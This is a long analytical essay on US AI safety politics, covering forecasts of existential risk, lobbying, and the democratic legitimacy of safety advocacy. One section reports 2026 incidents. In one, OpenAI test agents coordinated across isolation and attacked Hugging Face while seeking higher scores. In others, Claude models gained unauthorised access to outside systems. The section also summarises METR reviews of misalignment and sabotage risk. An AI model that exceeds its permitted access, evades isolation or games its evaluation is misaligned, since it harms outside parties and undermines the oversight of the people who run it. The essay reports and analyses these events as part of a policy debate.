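Congress has refused to pass the law the industry wants most, one overriding state AI laws, despite the president's support and Leading the Future's money. But there are no binding federal rules for frontier models, and many of the companies' allies would be content with that. The lack of rules is due partly to lobbying and partly to Congress passing few laws on anything. American lawmaking generally favours whoever wants to stop a bill, because supporters have to win in both chambers and then persuade a president or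 governor, and opponents can block the bill at any of those stages.

The advocates have done much better at setting the agenda. The clearest example is the White House's turn to outside audits, an idea the advocates and their donors had kept promoting. OpenAI's runaway agents and company insiders who said publicly that they were frightened also contributed to that turn.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the US House with Public First's support and can introduce federal bills starting in January. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and is already discussing the 2028 elections.

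## How well supported are the predictions of catastrophe?

Critics who call the advocates' beliefs extreme often mean that little evidence supports those beliefs, a charge that polls and donation records can't test. Predictions vary widely, even among computer scientists. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. A legislator who hears both has to ask what evidence either man could offer to persuade a doubter.

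### Can anyone justify a number?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can justify an estimate of extinction risk from AI well enough for governments to use it. They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. But they say that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's hunch does not provide one.

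Most risk estimates come from counting past cases. An insurer works out a driver's chance of a crash from the records of a group of similar drivers, which forecasters call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. For AI, forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

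A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that nearly wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as size increases, so they can estimate how often large ones happen. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate roughly how big an asteroid must be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. There is no such theory for AI, because the outcome depends on technical progress and on how governments and companies respond to it.

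In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes control, and warned that averages mislead when estimates of each step differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose one expert gives a step a 50% chance and another gives it 0.1%. The ordinary average is about 25%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 2%. The choice of average changes the result more than tenfold, and modellers have no observations of AI that would show which choice is right.

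That leaves personal judgement. Legislators might reasonably trust the judgement of someone with a good record, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a record can help much. Predicting elections well doesn't show that someone can predict alien landings. The usual ways of scoring forecasters also barely penalise those who overestimate the probability of very rare events. To show this, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except that he never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Under a standard rule that scores the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that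 the first forecaster would score better.

The figure of a hundred million is based on the two forecasters answering different questions, so that luck in which questions each one gets hides the difference between them. If they answer the same questions, the number of questions falls to roughly 100,000, of which about 1,000 would concern events with a true probability below 1%. Overestimates are therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But the largest tournament on such risks had only 172 questions, so their practical conclusion still holds.

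Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who become AI researchers tend to believe that AI can change the world. Forecasting attracts effective altruists, and among safety advocates a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside the reasons forecasters might estimate too low. A researcher with shares in an AI company has a motive to do so, for example, as does an official who fears ridicule from colleagues. They leave these reasons aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict others, which may be a sound rule for politics but doesn't help determine how large the risk is.

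### Acting without a number

A legislator who declines to state a probability of catastrophe still has to act on one. Suppose an audit rule would cost $2 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. If that chance is *p* without the rule, the rule saves an average of *p* × 0.1 × $10 trillion a year, so it pays for itself when *p* is above 0.2%. A senator who votes against the rule because of its cost is acting as though *p* were lower than that.

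The same calculation shows how precise an estimate of *p* each measure requires. A ban that removed the risk entirely but cost $500 billion a year would pay for itself only if *p* were above 5%. A legislator who vaguely believes the yearly risk is near 1% therefore has reason to support the audits and oppose the ban. This reasoning works only if the loss is finite. Some people count every human who might ever live as part of the loss, and then even a tiny probability seems to justify any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely it is that God exists.

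One reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can call the forecasts so unreliable and still state that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk". That is a judgement about probability too, and so is their remark that a 15% chance of doom is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. The reader's point is fair. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts against any confident figure given to legislators, including LeCun's estimate of zero.

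In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a different defence of using numbers. She argued that probabilities let other people check who has been right about AI progress, whereas "serious" and "speculative" are too vague for anyone to prove wrong. This is a good reason to want forecasts of events that will soon either happen or not, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts. It is a much weaker reason to want forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be alive to check them if extinction happened.

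Another of their readers raised a problem that better forecasting would not solve. To work out how much a measure would reduce the risk, policymakers need to know what would happen without it. This is easy with an asteroid, which will keep approaching if nobody acts. But AI companies already work on making their products controllable as part of their ordinary business, so it is hard to say what "no precautions" would mean. The audit example above assumed a reduction of a tenth, but a real legislator would have to guess the figure.

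### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to unfold over decades. According to course notes from Aalborg University, they think existing institutions are enough to keep people in control. They consider the idea of superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and they want governments to prepare society to absorb shocks rather than restrict development.

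The argument depends on a distinction between a capability and its use. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, separates the invention of a method from the development of products and from the spread of those products. A laboratory may announce a model that reads scans better than a radiologist, but a company must then turn it into a product, a regulator must approve it, and hospitals must rearrange their work around it. These steps take years, which gives people time to notice and correct problems.

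The economy has so far behaved roughly as people who consider AI a normal technology expected, but slow adoption cannot prove them right. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes this objection, accepting that effects may arrive gradually at first but denying that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. Slow adoption also offers only partial protection. It limits harm that comes from millions of people using AI, but a company uses its own models long before hospitals do, and a model could do something disastrous inside that company before anyone else adopted it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats the company's internal use of its models as a likelier source of catastrophe than its customers' use.

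Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a worldview, opposed to a "superintelligence worldview", in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They say that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost true by definition to the people who hold them. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell notes that their argument does not apply to laws about AI's present harms, such as deepfakes. Critics of SB 1047 could cite Narayanan and Kapoor in support, but supporters of a moratorium on all state AI laws could not.

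### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough attempt to forecast the risk took place in 2022, just before ChatGPT made AI a political subject. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, recruited 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, mostly about geopolitics. Over four months and four stages, participants gave estimates and reasons and tried to persuade one another (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The institute paid them for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

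It is hard to reward forecasters for accuracy when the question is whether humanity will survive until 2100, so the tournament's organisers rewarded them for predicting what other forecasters would say. In earlier trials, on topics such as the effects of Covid policies, this method had produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call the tournament the best exercise of its kind, object that the method works only if effort brings people closer to the truth. With little evidence to study, forecasters may converge on whatever figure is already well known.

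The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less, which is below the median superforecaster's estimate. So critics cannot use the superforecasters' lower estimates to show that AI experts all hold the same view.

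Four months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. The organisers reported that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. If the groups disagreed only because they had different information, sharing it should have brought them closer together.

The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The worried participants, all specialists, gave a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Again, neither side changed its estimates much. The organisers asked them to look for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best candidates was an independent evaluator finding that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown.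 The participants expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about a twentieth of the gap.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. Asked about the next thousand years, and about a wider set of bad outcomes that included a collapse in population or well-being, the sceptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Many sceptics, then, thought disaster was possible but that this century was too soon. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the organisers traced many of the disagreements to worldviews that had little to do with AI in particular. One person starts from the observation that predictions of doom have nearly always failed and that societies usually adapt, while another starts from the thought that a more intelligent species tends to get its way. Both starting points are defensible, and no experiment tests either directly.

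Ordinary evidence fails to bring such people together, even when they reason correctly. Suppose something happens that is twice as likely if AI is going to destroy humanity as if it isn't. A superforecaster who began at 0.38% should move to about 0.76%, and an AI expert who began at 3% should move to about 5.8%, so the gap between them grows. To bring the superforecaster even to where the AI expert began, the event would have to be roughly eight times as likely if AI is going to destroy humanity, and evidence that strong is rare before the catastrophe itself.

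### Do people worry because they know more?

Advocates sometimes suggest that sceptics disagree because they have not read the arguments. Field's survey is the best-known evidence for this. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large AI conference, and 111 answered. He asked how familiar they were with several terms from safety research, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with almost any goal will tend to seek things like self-preservation because these help them achieve it. Only 21% knew this term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

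People who knew the safety terms worried more. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field concluded that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

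The link is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The groups are also small. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well, and the 15% of them who trusted the off switch amount to about four people. Most of the ten or so safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study.

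A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Reading about instrumental convergence may make people worry, but people who already worry have a reason to read about it, and those who find the subject silly soon stop reading. Theologians know more theological terms than atheists do, mostly because believers are more likely to study theology. A sceptic could even use Field's data to argue the opposite, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others.

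Field ran one test of whether reading a warning about technology makes people more worried. He gave participants a short text, chosen at random from three such warnings and one ordinary news article, and asked about their beliefs before and after. Their worry rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far, split among four texts, and each read for less than five minutes, so this is a poor test of what a year of study might do. Still, it doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change sides if someone explained the problem to them. On one point there was little to explain, because 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% thought those risks overstated, quite a few people must have held both views.

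### What forecasters got wrong about AI progress

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had expected much slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off.

| Question from the 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
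|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from AI by 2100, median estimate | 0.38% | 3% |
| Probability given to the score AI reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The same for MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The same for QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Probability given to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

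The experts' better forecasts about AI do not show that they were better forecasters overall. The institute also scored forecasts about climate technology, where both groups had been too hopeful. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against a median forecast of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. The experts had expected faster progress in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend.

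The institute found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their long-term fears, so it could not use that accuracy, as it had hoped, to judge whose fears to believe. The most accurate quarter of participants were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

Forecasts made since then have often underestimated the pace of progress as well. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, so he belongs to the movement that critics distrust, but he also reported that his own forecasts were too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most others predicted less. AI had solved 94% by September.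 In December 2024 the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that the heads of AI companies, whom many people accuse of hype, had been only slightly too optimistic.

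Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in a survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and fairly close on most other tests. The one large miss was on a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was again too low. Todd agrees that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on economic output and employment by now. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which models can improve much faster than the economy changes.

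*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that both groups on the institute's standing panel raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to May 2026.

People who underrated AI progress did not necessarily underrate the risk of catastrophe, because extinction from AI requires more than progress. Its probability is roughly the chance that someone builds AI powerful enough to cause it, multiplied by the chance that such an AI would cause it. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 put the first at 40% by 2100 and the second at 1%, which gives 0.4%. If recent progress convinces her that powerful AI is certain to arrive, her estimate rises to 1%, which is still only a third of the experts' median. To go further, she would have to change her mind about how such an AI would behave and whether people could stop it, and a mathematics score is very little evidence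 about either.

Fast progress may well affect the second factor. If capabilities arrive sooner, companies and governments have less time to learn to control them, which was Coxon's main worry when he left Anthropic. But better AI may also help defenders find security holes or design vaccines. The first effect seems more likely to dominate while companies are racing one another, but that is a judgement about how people will behave, and none of the forecasts Todd scored measured it.

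The forecasting errors do weaken one sceptical argument, that dangerous AI is too distant to worry about. ITIF relied on it in 2020, and 42% of Field's respondents agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. People who still hold this view need a reason to expect the next forecast to be more reliable than the last few.

### What AI systems did in 2026

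Until recently, arguments about loss of control relied mostly on thought experiments and laboratory demonstrations. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. By mid-October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published a list of 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most from May or June.

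*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake of the kind Londoño described had given them internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no further case as serious. That is a low rate, but only about 2% of the records showed signs of internet access that called for a closer look, and Anthropic was searching its own records with its own model.

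Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects to the usual description of such events as "rogue" because the word attributes human rebellion to software and hides more practical questions. Moody is right that hatred or ambition isn't needed to explain what happened, since a program that pursues a high score in ways its developers never intended is enough. However, most serious warnings about AI don't assume hatred either. They describe systems that competently pursue a goal and disregard what people wanted, which is roughly what the agents did on a small scale.

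METR has also assessed whether such behaviour could currently lead to disaster. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk.

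The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. The company removed nothing, and METR kept its conclusions. METR had reached a similar verdict about Claude Opus 4 a year earlier, when it also gave limited capabilities as one reason for thinking sabotage unlikely to do serious harm. A security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic has meanwhile raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

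A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers AI that speeds up AI research, one way capabilities could stop being limited. The evaluators saw far more of the company's data this time and again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

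Sceptics can find a good deal of support in this record. An independent evaluator with no obvious wish to reassure people judged the present risk low, twice in three weeks. The worst incidents, some of them caused by human error, happened during hacking tests and killed nobody. Nothing in 2026 has contradicted the view that AI will have accidents like other technologies and that people will find and fix the causes. But sceptics can no longer say that AI systems do only what people tell them to, or that unsanctioned behaviour exists only in fiction.

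People who fear catastrophe can now point to evidence for one step in their argument, since AI systems have pursued goals in ways that their developers neither wanted nor noticed in time. They can add that a system judged safe because its capabilities are limited may not stay safe as they improve, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast they improve. But it does not follow that an agent which breaks into a website to improve its test score would kill everyone if it were more capable. That outcome would require several further steps, including companies failing to correct the behaviour as they learn more about it, and the incidents of 2026 provide little evidence of how likely each step is.

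If "extreme" means "weakly supported", it fairly describes both Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's zero. It does not describe the more modest belief that AI carries some risk of catastrophe, though nobody can yet say how much. METR's evaluators hold something close to that belief about future models, and they reached it by examining a company's own evidence.

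## Is it undemocratic for a committed minority to shape the law?

People do not gain the right to make the rules by giving a correct warning. A panel of excellent economists might set better taxes than Congress does, but most citizens would object if it set them without a vote. Critics can accept everything AI safety advocates say about the danger and still object to them on the same grounds. This objection is about legitimacy, meaning whether people who disagree with a law still have good reason to accept it as binding.

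### Reasons that other citizens can accept

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of what makes a law legitimate among people who disagree. He assumed that free people will always differ about religion, morality and how to live. A Catholic and an atheist can't settle their differences before they pass a law together, so they need reasons that don't depend on settling them. Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, calls this "public reason". Officials who support a law must sincerely think their reasons are sufficient and reasonably think that other citizens, as free and equal people, could accept them. Preventing injuries meets this standard, but obeying a particular church doesn't. Rawls treats secular philosophies the same way as religions, putting moral doctrines "on a level with religion".

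Some arguments about AI do rest on longtermism, a disputed moral doctrine whose supporters often point to the number of people who might live in the future. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, cite an estimate of 10^14 future people if humanity stays on Earth, or about 10,000 for each person now alive. They advise treating such figures with "a heavy grain of salt".

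Counting future people can decide whether a law seems worth having. Suppose a ban on superintelligence costs $500 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million. It then saves, on average, 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive each year, at $62.5 million per life, which is several times what American agencies usually consider worth spending to save a life. If the 10^14 future people count too, it saves about 100 million lives, at $5,000 each. A senator who votes for the ban only because of the second figure relies on the doctrine that people who may never exist count as much as her constituents. Many reasonable people reject that doctrine, so her reason is not a public one.

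An audit rule that cut the risk by the same amount for $2 billion a year would cost $250,000 for each living person saved. A senator can support it without any view about the far future. She could also support the ban on those terms if she thought it would cut the yearly risk by one in ten thousand, since the cost would then fall to $625,000 a life. Public reason therefore rules out a ban only when its supporters can't justify it without counting people who don't yet exist.

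It also doesn't rule out all concern for the future. Rawls counts the values in the preamble to the US Constitution as public, and these include the blessings of liberty for "our posterity". The wish to leave one's grandchildren a habitable world clearly qualifies. Some longtermists also accept that governments shouldn't make people now alive sacrifice much more for the far future than they are willing to. Opponents of regulation must also rely on public values. Someone who votes against audits because they might delay a posthuman civilisation is relying on a private doctrine, while someone who worries about delays to new medicines is not.

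Rawls also limited the factual claims that can support a law. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) quotes his rule that citizens may appeal to the methods and conclusions of science "when these are not controversial". A critic might say that this rules out any law based on forecasts of extinction, which are plainly controversial. But the forecast that AI poses no such risk is controversial too, and a legislature that could use neither would have no way to decide. Rawls's 1997 essay has a more workable standard, "ascertainable evidence and facts open to public view". The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents meets that standard, but most of the company records that METR's evaluators saw inside Anthropic don't, because voters can't inspect them. A disclosure law would make more of that evidence public, and even a sceptic could accept that as a reason to pass it.

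Rawls's idea of public reason places few demands on the advocates themselves. He applied it to judges, officials and candidates for office, and exempted churches, universities, the media and other associations. Even a legislator may cite a religious or philosophical doctrine if she gives sufficient public reasons "in due course". So a senator could quote a longtermist book in a speech if she also explained why the bill makes sense for people alive today.

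Philosophers disagree about which laws the requirement covers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, Rawls limited it to constitutional essentials, such as the right to vote, and matters of basic justice, such as the distribution of income. He let legislators vote according to their wider beliefs on other matters, so the requirement probably doesn't cover a duty to file safety reports. Others, including Charles Larmore, apply it wherever one person or group coerces another. On that view, the fines in SB 53 need a public justification, and the prison terms in Sanders and Casar's bill need one even more. If the danger is real, protecting living people from mass death is a good enough reason on either view.

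### An unrepresentative field

Some of the sharpest criticism of the advocates' influence came from inside their own field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp warn against giving a "tiny minority" privileged influence over the fate of humanity. At the time, Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

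Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines a strong form of longtermism with transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Transhumanism is the view that it is good for humans to become, or give way to, more capable beings. Total utilitarianism is the view that people should produce as much total well-being as possible, partly by bringing more happy people into existence. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people hold all three beliefs. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men.

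These beliefs affect which dangers the field studies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to found it, defined existential risk so that a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" counts as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that if humanity lived sustainably and equitably for another billion years without major technical progress, this definition would put that future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Anyone who accepts the definition has a reason to regard a permanent halt to advanced AI as a disaster.

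Cremer and Kemp complained that the field was too keen on AI. Toby Ord had called AI the largest existential risk of the coming century, and they criticized him for recommending research on making advanced AI safe instead of delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. ITIF had said nearly the opposite about "AI alarmists" a year earlier. The criticism also fits the field less well now that some of its members campaign for a pause or a ban.

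Cremer and Kemp's argument has less force against the laws that advocates have obtained. They accept that most people would agree on avoiding extinction, and that an unrepresentative view may still be right. SB 53 refers to deaths and property damage, which people don't need to be transhumanists to want to prevent. The argument does apply to harms the law leaves out, such as wrongful denials of benefits. A drafting group that included people who had lost benefits that way might well have chosen to cover them.

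They also fear what governments might do in the name of survival. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which underpins much of American surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons. Bostrom has discussed fitting everyone with a tag carrying cameras and microphones, so the authorities could stop anyone from using a technology capable of destroying civilisation.

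The worry is reasonable, because fear of extinction has led some philosophers to conclusions that most supporters of democracy would reject. In *Existential risk and equal political liberty*, Porter and Gibbons start from Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing what place they will have in society. They argue that such people would care so much about existential risk that they would have reason not to insist on democracy, since nobody knows which political system keeps the risk lowest. Their argument is a problem for anyone who cites Rawls to dismiss existential risk as a fringe concern, but it is also the kind of reasoning Cremer and Kemp fear. A worldwide ban that governments enforced by monitoring everyone's computers would deserve this objection, but a duty to publish a safety plan gives the state no comparable power.

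Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to approve policies on such risks. This might not help critics of AI regulation, because most adults Quinnipiac polled in September 2026 wanted AI development to slow down or stop. Cremer and Kemp also note that people who favour genetically modified crops or nuclear power often complain that citizens are too cautious.

### On whose terms?

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, raised a related question in their *Science* article *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They argued that the technical research then dominating AI safety could not answer the critical questions by itself. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes their alternative as a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system as part of the society that uses it.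 If an agency uses a model to decide who gets disability benefits, for example, an engineer can measure how often the model makes mistakes. A sociotechnical study would also examine whether claimants can appeal, whether staff dare to overrule the model, and who saves money when a claim is denied.

Such questions matter for catastrophes too. A laboratory may have an excellent test for dangerous behaviour and still release a dangerous model because its managers punish anyone who reports a bad result. SB 53 deals with that problem by protecting whistleblowers, which is a rule about organisations rather than software. So Lazar and Nelson's argument is a reason to put a wider range of people in charge of AI safety, and it doesn't require anyone to stop worrying about extinction.

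Mike Solana, who writes Pirate Wires, is among the critics of widening the term "AI safety". Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes him complaining of a "purposeful confusion of terms" that lumps threats to civilisation together with the diversity of the people in AI-generated pictures. He has a point, since calling something a "safety bill" tells voters very little if it could concern either. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) takes the broader view and argues that every effort to prevent harm from AI should be judged on its merits. Legislators can do that without agreeing on what the term means, by asking whom each bill protects, what it protects them from and what its drawbacks are.

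Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan wrote their 2023 essay in reply to the one-sentence statement on extinction. They argued that if the signatories believed existing AI or its immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should have shut down their data centres at once. They added that signatories who believed the danger was further off should have put harms already under way first.

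The dilemma leaves out people who don't know when the danger will arrive but think preparing for it will take years. It also dates from 2023, when, according to the essay, most signatories thought runaway AI was a way off. Coxon thought it might be close and did act on that belief, resigning in September 2026. The challenge still applies to executives who say the danger is close but keep training larger models, though competition gives them a partial excuse.

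They also asked "whether there is, anywhere, a democratic majority for creating such systems at all". In the United States, there is no majority for creating them at full speed. But the polls of 2026 give little evidence on whether most people would want superintelligence if someone could show it to be safe.

*Nature*'s June 2023 editorial argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argued that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences, reproduced these passages, and its director, Amba Kak, told *Nature* that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". The editorial's proposed remedy was to invite researchers who study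 AI's harms and people from the communities most exposed to them. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post, quotes this proposal and faults the editorial for dismissing the risk "without engagement".

The first charge has turned out mostly wrong about regulation in America, where fear of catastrophe helped to produce SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It may be right about the race, since many people who expect superintelligence also want their own country to have it first. The second charge was fair in 2023, when senators were hearing mostly from executives. But senators can hear from more people and still take extinction seriously, though the editorial's headline told readers to stop talking about it.

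### Does talk of extinction displace present harms?

Much of this criticism assumes that attention to extinction comes at the expense of harms that AI already causes. In *Nature and the Machines*, a reply to the editorial, Price and Connelly (2023) called it absurd to think that people could not worry about two things at once. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) also argued for discussing both. But people can worry about two things and still neglect one, so evidence is needed on whether attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms.

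*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best test so far. In three experiments, different groups read five news items about AI wiping out humanity, about its present harms or about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter.

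Participants thought AI was more likely to cause bias, misinformation and job losses than extinction, and reading the extinction stories mostly did not reduce those worries. In the second experiment, though, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. That drop was probably a fluke, because the larger third experiment found a 0.11-point rise, too small to distinguish from chance.

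The experiments tested members of the public, so they don't show what happens in a legislature, where committee time is limited and one bill can push another off the calendar. Researchers may also lose grant money to a fashionable topic even if nobody's opinions change.

The political record doesn't suggest much distraction either. By 2025 states had enough rules on deepfakes and hiring software that Congress considered suspending them all. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract from more immediate problems, so at least some legislators were aware of the risk. When the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Fight for the Future, which had campaigned against AI surveillance for years, did not treat the subject as a distraction.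 Its *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) demanded rules against both present and future harm, and told Congress to listen to affected communities and independent experts instead of doing whatever the companies asked.

The danger that advocates will bargain away other people's protections looks bigger than the danger that they will distract from other harms. The draft Great American AI Act paired audits of the leading AI companies with a suspension of state AI laws. Advocates who cared only about catastrophe might have accepted that trade, which would have hurt people facing discrimination by hiring software. The trade did not happen, but Anthropic's draft bill shows that a similar one could come up again. For anyone worried that catastrophic risk will displace other concerns, the preemption clauses in such bills matter more than the amount of news coverage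 about extinction.

### What a minority may do in a democracy

People with unpopular views may write, organise, petition their representatives and ask others to vote with them. If only majorities were allowed to do this, a democracy would soon have no way to replace the majority view. The safety advocates have mostly kept to these methods. California's legislators could amend Wiener's bills, Newsom could veto one of them, and voters can vote any of these politicians out of office.

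This defence is weaker when the influence is hard to see. A voter who hears a senator argue for a bill can't tell whether a donor paid the salary of the aide who researched it. Executive action also has fewer checks than legislation, so a donor-funded network's role in the chip controls deserves more scrutiny than an open letter does. The right to petition is a right to a hearing, and neither advocacy groups nor companies that send lobbyists can cite it to justify paying for better access than others have.

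Defenders of the advocates can also cite the campaign against the British slave trade. Twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded its London committee in 1787, and Parliament abolished the trade twenty years later. Quakers were a small religious minority whose beliefs most of their neighbours found odd. Rawls himself thought the abolitionists' cause satisfied public reason, because a case against slavery can rest on equal liberty without appealing to God.

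But people remember campaigns like this one because the campaigners were right. Determined minorities also pressed for Prohibition, which the United States wrote into its Constitution in 1919 and repealed in 1933, and for state laws that sterilised people whom officials judged unfit. A law's origin among a few campaigners therefore doesn't count against it, but this history doesn't show that the next such campaign deserves to win. Because committed campaigners can be wrong, legislators have a reason to prefer measures they can easily undo. A reporting duty that proves useless can lapse after five years, while rebuilding an industry after a long ban would be much harder.

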